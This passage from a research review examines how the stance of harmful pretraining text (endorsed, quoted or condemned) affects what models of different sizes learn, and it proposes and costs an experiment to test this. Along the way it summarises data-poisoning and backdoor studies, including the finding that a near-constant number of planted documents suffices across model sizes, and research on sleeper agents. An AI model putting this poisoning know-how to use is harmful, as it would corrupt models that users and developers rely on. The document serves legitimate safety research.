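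Enkhbayar's model also learned to produce a warning alongside insecure code, and kept producing both. A learned warning seems to prevent harm when something outside the model acts on it. In Maini and colleagues' work, the search acted on the marker, so the result doesn't show that the marker by itself made the model less likely to write harmful text.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained a small model similar to BERT on about 100 million words and measured how often it preferred a stereotype to its opposite. About 3.4% of the sentences in the training text were toxic or hateful. In one version of the text, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote these sentences to remove the toxicity but keep the meaning, which produced a "surprisingly small" drop in bias.

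Deleting the toxic sentences reduced bias significantly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt the model's performance by about as much but didn't reduce bias as much, so the smaller corpus can't explain the result. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the Llama model brought its own biases into the rewritten text. The rewrites may also have used politer words but kept the prejudiced meaning, which a model could still learn. Maini and colleagues' rewriting, by contrast, changed the author's attitude toward the content.

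The two studies can't be compared directly because Trhlik and colleagues measured a model's preferences between sentences rather than the text it writes. Both used a single model size, and Trhlik and colleagues recommend retesting promising methods on larger models.

### When in training the text appears

The objective view predicts that late condemnations leak more than early ones, and implicit meta-learning predicts the opposite. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing of the rewritten pages, refusals and markers from Maini and colleagues' work. Its 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens, with this material added from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Until it was added, the models trained only on safe text.

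With ordinary text generation, the base models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that trained only on safe text was the least safe. When a search used the marker to choose continuations, starting at the beginning worked best. Starting early also made safe and harmful text easier to distinguish using a model's internal state, especially with the marker. So the models whose internal states best separated safe from harmful text weren't the safest in ordinary generation.

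Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge first, so that it can connect safety material to ideas it already has. That fits the view that a model must know something before it can use a frame. The models that started on safety material earlier also saw more of it, but they point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so timing probably matters too. Most of the material had already lost its harmful wording, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much condemned content leaks early or late.

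Tice and colleagues also tested adding documents late in training. With discussion of AI removed from the rest of the text, a model given aligned documents throughout training gave misaligned answers to 4.2% of article questions. Adding the documents only during midtraining lowered the rate to 2.3%, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Misaligned documents also affected the base models more when added late than when spread throughout. Late documents lost this advantage after assistant training, when the model given aligned documents throughout gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time and a model given them only at the very end of pretraining did so 15.2% of the time.

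These results support the objective view's prediction that order matters, with later text having more influence on the base model. It's still unclear whether that holds for condemned content, because the aligned documents mostly taught a model what to do instead.

### Adding toxic text without a frame

The poor results for models trained only on safe text suggest that some exposure to harmful text is useful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied this by adding posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content, to a clean web corpus. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixtures containing 0% to 25% 4chan text, keeping the amount of clean text constant.

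Base models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output and were also better at detecting toxic statements. Li and colleagues steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal state during generation. With this steering, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than the model trained on none, but only up to a certain share of 4chan text.

Recognition and toxic behaviour therefore rose together until a further step used the recognition to limit the behaviour. This matches the prompting results, where larger models were better at labelling toxic comments and often wrote more toxic text. However, Li and colleagues didn't vary the frame. Adding 4chan posts shows what a model learns from hostile text, which is closer to E − N than to a comparison between stances.

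Li and colleagues tested only one size of language model, but they explain their results by superposition, which eases as networks widen. When a network represents N features in M dimensions and N is larger than M, some pair of features must overlap by at least

√[(N − M) ÷ ((N − 1) × M)].

Their toy network had 12 features and 4 dimensions, so the minimum was 0.43. With 8 dimensions it would be 0.21. Li and colleagues showed that a network can also separate a feature without growing. As a rare feature's share of the training data rose, its overlap with the other features fell sharply. A small model that sees many examples of toxic text might therefore represent toxicity more cleanly than a larger model that sees very few.

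### Planted claims in models of different sizes

Studies of planted text do compare model sizes, but the planted text always supports the behaviour under test. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, larger models also trained on more planted text. The table therefore pairs models that had different planted shares but saw similar numbers of planted tokens, which gives a better idea of how much size contributed to the shift towards the favoured company. The token counts are calculated from Graf and colleagues' figure of 40 training tokens per parameter.

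| Smaller model | Planted tokens | Shift | Larger model | Planted tokens | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 709 million parameters | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150 million parameters | 600,000 | 16.0 points | 1.3 billion parameters | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65 million parameters | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 709 million parameters | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

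The larger model shifted slightly more in one pair and less in the other two. This suggests that most of the apparent effect of size came from the amount of planted text. However, the larger models reached similar shifts when the planted text was diluted about ten times as much.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found something similar for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular cue. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the number of planted documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly the same.

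If this holds for other kinds of text, a harmful passage won't become harmless just because the corpus grows. A backdoor is an unusually easy case, though, because its rare cue seldom appears elsewhere in the corpus, so little other text contradicts what the model learns about it. Wei and colleagues' results for memorised passwords show that dilution matters for some content. The models that Souly and colleagues trained on larger corpora also had more parameters, which may have offset the dilution.

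The effects that remain after a model becomes an assistant matter more to developers. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned models of all five sizes on the same chat and safety examples, which contained no planted claims. The table shows the results for models whose pretraining text included 0.1% planted claims. The last row covers claims written as plain paragraphs instead of labelled exchanges between a user and an assistant.

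| Model parameters | 65 million | 150 million | 260 million | 709 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in base model (points) | 18.6 | 20.1 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Shift after assistant training (points) | 7.4 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Share of shift that remained | 40% | 28% | 25% | 4% | 14% |
| Shift after assistant training, plain paragraphs (points) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

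The base models shifted by about the same amount at every size, but the larger ones kept much less of the shift after assistant training. This fits poorly with the view that larger models hold on to harmful content more firmly. Larger models may learn to separate claims on web pages from what an assistant should say, or the same assistant training may change them more. Graf and colleagues' results fit both explanations, but don't show what would happen if the text condemned the claim.

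The trend may also be less regular than it looks. At the lowest planted share, 0.001%, the shift after assistant training was between 1.5 and 4.2 points at every model size and didn't fall steadily with size. Scores are based on only 20 test items for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of a few points are probably not meaningful. The largest model was small by current standards.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) cites earlier research which found that a planted behaviour was harder to remove from larger models. That research studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a cue triggers a hidden behaviour. Because the behaviour was linked to a specific cue, later training on ordinary examples without the cue may have done little to change it. By contrast, Graf and colleagues planted a general preference between companies, which assistant training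 could more easily disturb.

The same contrast appears when the planted text is in the assistant training itself. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that 100 planted examples made models misjudge the tone of texts, and that a 3-billion-parameter model had over twice the error rate of a 770-million-parameter one. Larger models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* describes a second test in that work, where the planted examples were meant to make models produce useless output. In that test, the two smaller models performed similarly and the 11-billion-parameter model was less susceptible. The effect of size therefore depends on the behaviour, even when all the text endorses it.

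### Filtering a topic as models grow

Filtering experiments give an indirect measure of how well larger models learn from the harmful text that the filter misses. If larger models needed only a few remaining passages, filtering would lose its effect as models grew. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. In one version they removed whole documents that a classifier labelled as medical, and in another only the medical tokens.

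Filtering became more effective as models grew. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

Larger models therefore didn't make up for the missing text by learning more from what remained. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. The larger filtered models probably learned more medicine from the remaining text than the smaller ones did, but a smaller share of what the full text would have taught them. This resembles case A in the invented figures for leakage, where absolute leakage rises with size but the leakage share falls. Model size and training data grew together here too, so the trend can't be attributed to parameter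 count alone.

The filter also removed medical terms regardless of the author's stance, from warnings about quack remedies as well as from advertisements for them. The results therefore provide a useful baseline for frames but don't test them. A condemning frame would match token filtering only if a larger model learned almost nothing from the harmful words after it.

Filtering made refusals easier to teach in Rathi and Radford's study. After training to refuse medical questions, the models with token filtering generalised the refusals more widely than the unfiltered model did. This seems to conflict with Maini and colleagues' finding that models trained only on safe text complied with more harmful requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that removing knowledge differs from removing toxic language. A model can learn to decline medical questions without knowing the answers, but it may need examples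 of abuse to recognise unfamiliar forms of it.

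## An experiment that would separate the views

The closest precedent for the missing experiment is Souly and colleagues' study of backdoors. They trained models of four sizes with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, and repeated everything with three random seeds, making 72 models. An experimenter could keep that design but replace the backdoors with harmful passages presented in different frames.

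### Passages and frames

The passages should be about invented things, because a real claim would already appear in the training text in frames we don't know. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had GPT-4 write passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Harmful versions could include claims (an invented tablet makes it safe to drive after drinking), procedures (an invented mixture ruins a teacher's shoes) and attitudes (the people of an invented town are thieves). Frames may affect each kind differently, so a reasonable set would have 400 passages of each kind, each about 100 tokens long.

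Each model trains on one version of all 1,200 passages. For the claim "Two Corvel tablets make it safe to drive after three beers", the versions might begin like this:

| Version | Words before the claim |
|---|---|
| Endorsed | "I have relied on this for many years:" |
| Quoted | "The barman leaned over and told the customer:" |
| Condemned | "This dangerous lie has already killed several people:" |
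| Neutral | "The second line of the page is this:" |
| Absent | No claim, only ordinary web text of the same length |

These frames are each eight words long, and the full frames would each be about 100 tokens. The neutral version shows the passage's effect without a stance, and the absent version controls for leakage.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, show how to keep everything else the same. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced 0.2% of the text blocks with documents they had chosen. The institute's own run, with the same seed and data order, served as the control.

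Several other details would need care:

- **Copies.** Each passage should appear about 64 times, with the same rewordings in every version. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a model learned a passage it saw once and then lost it. Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model could fill in missing details of invented biographies almost perfectly after 16 copies, but a small model may need more.
- **Position.** Half the passages should have the frame before them and half after. If a frame works by changing what the model learns from the harmful words, the stance gap should mostly vanish when the frame comes after.
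- **Predictability.** A frame that leads the model to expect the harmful words could reduce learning without any effect of stance, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment with Spanish answers. The experimenter should therefore measure the loss on the passage after each frame and choose frames with similar losses.
- **Contrary documents.** Half the passages should have separate documents that contradict them without repeating them, such as a pharmacist's leaflet on Corvel. These would be the same in every version, including the control.
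- **Overlap.** No two passages should share a sentence. Wei and colleagues inserted some test items that shared sentences with items they had held out. Their models then got over half the held-out items right, while models without the inserted text got almost none.

### Sizes, data and seeds

Four of the Pythia sizes would suit the experiment: 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, spanning a factor of about 100. In one arm, every model would train on the same 138 billion tokens. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) used a similar design, with five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. In the other arm, each model would train on 20 tokens per parameter, from 1.4 billion tokens for the smallest to 138 billion for the largest. The largest model's runs would serve both arms.

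The number of inserted documents would stay the same throughout. Including the contrary documents, they would make up less than 2% of the smallest model's scaled corpus. Chang and colleagues' results support keeping the arms separate. When they exposed partly trained OLMo models to invented facts, a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, but checkpoints that had trained on more text gained no more than earlier ones.

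Every version should use the same three seeds, so that the models being compared start from the same parameters and are trained on the same ordinary text in the same order. More seeds would be better, but Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 seeds for their Pythia models would cost about $10 million.

Sampling error also limits what the experiment could detect. If the rates of harmful behaviour were 10% in the control, 30% after endorsed text and 20% after condemned text, the leakage share would be 0.5. With 200 passages in each comparison and three seeds, the margin of error on that share would be about ±0.2, before counting any real differences between seeds. The experiment could distinguish a share of 0.9 from one of 0.5, but not 0.6 from 0.5.

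### Five outcomes

A model could recall the Corvel claim perfectly and never recommend the tablets, so the experiment should measure recall and several kinds of behaviour separately.

| Outcome | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Recall of the content | "According to the claim about Corvel, how many tablets does a driver need?" |
| Unprompted production | A user who has had three beers asks how to get home, without mentioning Corvel |
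| Production in a hostile context | The model continues a forum thread that mocks drink-driving laws |
| Production with condemnation attached | The share of replies that repeat the claim in order to reject it |
| Agreement with the stance | The model's preference between two nearly identical answers, one recommending the tablets and one warning against them |

The recall test should also include paraphrases and questions that combine several sentences, as Chang and colleagues' test did. In their experiments, a new fact raised the probability of the original sentence most, that of a paraphrase less, and that of a conclusion drawn from several sentences least.

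A single toxicity score would merge these outcomes. Suppose one model repeats a hostile remark about the invented town in 20 of 100 replies and endorses it every time, while another repeats it in 20 replies but rejects it in 15 of them. A classifier that reacts to the remark itself would give both models the same score. Jain and colleagues calculated each model's average toxicity, the expected toxicity of its worst reply, and the chance of at least one toxic reply. They found similar trends with all three scores, but all three rely on the same classifier, so their agreement can't show whether larger models endorse more hostile language or only repeat more of it.

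### What each view predicts

| View | Stance gap as size grows | Leakage as size grows | Leakage share as size grows | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models learn the author's attitude | Widens | Falls, or rises more slowly than the effect of endorsed text | Falls | A flat or rising share in unprompted production |
| Larger models take content from any frame | Stays small, or widens only because endorsed text has more effect | Rises | Stays close to 1 | Flat or falling leakage in recall, while endorsed text has a growing effect |
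| The objective matters more than size | Follows the effect of endorsed text | Follows the effect of endorsed text | Stays about the same | A share that changes more across the four sizes than it does when the loss changes |

Comparing model sizes would test the first view well but might not separate the other two, because both predict rising leakage and a steady share if endorsed text has more effect on larger models. The experiment therefore also needs models trained with a different loss, such as Askell and colleagues' context distillation applied to questions about each inserted document. If the objective matters most, this loss should lower the share at every size, and by more than a hundredfold increase in parameters does.

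The contrary documents would provide another test. Under the objective view, they should reduce leakage at every size, though perhaps more in larger models. If the share fell with size only for passages that had contrary documents, size would matter only where the corpus contained a reason to reject the claim.

Leakage could also rise with size in recall while the share fell in unprompted production, which would support each view about size on a different outcome. The experimenter should decide in advance that recall tests the view about content and unprompted production tests the view about attitude, rather than choosing afterwards whichever result suits a view.

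If endorsed text barely changes a model's behaviour, none of the three measures is informative. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents about a fact generally helped models learn it but did not guarantee that they would. The first step should therefore be to check that the endorsed version has a clear effect at every model size.

### What it would cost

Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on H100 graphics processors to train each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, including assistant training. That comes to about $35,000 per model at their assumed price of $1.75 an hour, so training five versions with three seeds each would cost about $525,000 at that size alone.

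The estimates below scale their figure by the number of parameters and tokens. Wei and colleagues' training times support this method, at least between their two model sizes. Their 8-billion-parameter model had about 6.9 times as many parameters as their 1-billion-parameter one and took 6.7 times as long to train on the same 100 billion tokens. Very small models use the hardware less efficiently, so the estimates for them are probably too low.

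| Design, with three seeds | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four sizes, five versions, 550 billion tokens each | 382,000 | $668,000 |
| Four sizes, five versions, both data arms, up to 138 billion tokens | 99,000 | $174,000 |
| The same, but with all versions mixed in one run, plus a control | 40,000 | $69,000 |
| Sizes from 14 million to 1.4 billion, both data arms, up to 28 billion tokens | 4,500 | $7,800 |
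| Four existing models, five versions, inserted in a final 1 billion tokens | 700 | $1,200 |

The second design is expensive but realistic for a well-funded group. Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 hours on the older A100 processors for their whole project. The arm with scaled data adds less than 4% to the cost because its smaller models train on little text.

Giving each passage a random version within the same run would save money. This would work best for measuring recall, which concerns one passage at a time. For general behaviour, the versions could affect each other. Banaei and colleagues found that inserting arXiv papers raised the log-likelihood of held-out papers by 0.042 nats per token over the control run, while the inserted papers gained only another 0.023. Similarly, a model trained on passages that endorse hostility toward one invented town might become hostile to all the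 invented towns, including those in passages that condemn the hostility. Mixing would also let the model compare frames within one corpus, which might teach it to tell them apart.

Smaller models would make the full design affordable for a university group. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters on two H200 processors, and their 1-billion and 1.8-billion-parameter models on eight. But their smaller models were too weak to give useful results on multiple-choice tests, so they compared prediction losses instead. In a study that stopped at 1.4 billion parameters, the models would likewise be too weak to give useful results on unprompted production. The study could also miss an effect that begins only at about that size, as the effect of reliability tags did in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' Pythia models.

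### Inserting the passages late

Inserting the text late in pretraining takes the least compute, and its effects can be large enough to measure. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers changed only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. Models that saw safety text instead of ordinary web text lost less of their refusal behavior after later training (7.2 versus 11.8 on one measure). Most of that gain remained when the models saw the safety text only once.

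However, late text affects a model differently from text spread throughout training. Wei and colleagues found that the final model had not memorised text inserted only in the first quarter of training, but had memorised more than usual when they inserted the text only in the last quarter. Banaei and colleagues found that documents from the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect. An experiment that inserts text late would therefore overstate leakage, though the leakage share might be less affected if the effects of endorsed and condemned text fade at the same rate.

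Tice and colleagues' results suggest that the timing of training documents can even reverse their effect. Documents about misaligned AI made the assistant better behaved when they were spread through pretraining, but inserting them only in the last billion tokens raised its rate of misaligned answers from 34.9% to 45.7%. An experimenter who tested only late insertion could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

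Late insertion also can't show whether a model learns what frames mean as it grows, because the model has already finished learning from its ordinary text. It is therefore best for testing the frames and the changed loss before doing full runs. A few full runs at the smaller sizes, with the same passages, would show how reliable the late-insertion results are.

### Models that already exist

Pythia is the best starting point for late insertion. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) includes a version with 14 million parameters, smaller than any in Biderman and colleagues' original set. Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its original run and got the same main result as in their full runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds ten seeds at each of five sizes, with 154 checkpoints per run, but only up to 410 million parameters. Its models could be used to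 estimate, with little compute, how much the stance gap varies between seeds.

Other families cover a narrower range or have fewer sizes. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) lists OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters among those with public checkpoints. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the DataDecide models, which have 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, with three seeds at each size. Wei and colleagues' models come in matched pairs with and without inserted text, but that text includes no harmful passages in different frames.

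The *Gaperon* (2025) models, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, may offer the quickest partial test. Their developers planted invented facts in the pretraining text for later research on misinformation, and released hundreds of checkpoints. Testing these checkpoints could show how recall of the planted facts changes with model size. It couldn't show whether an author's stance makes any difference, because the pretraining text has no matching versions in which the author condemns those facts.
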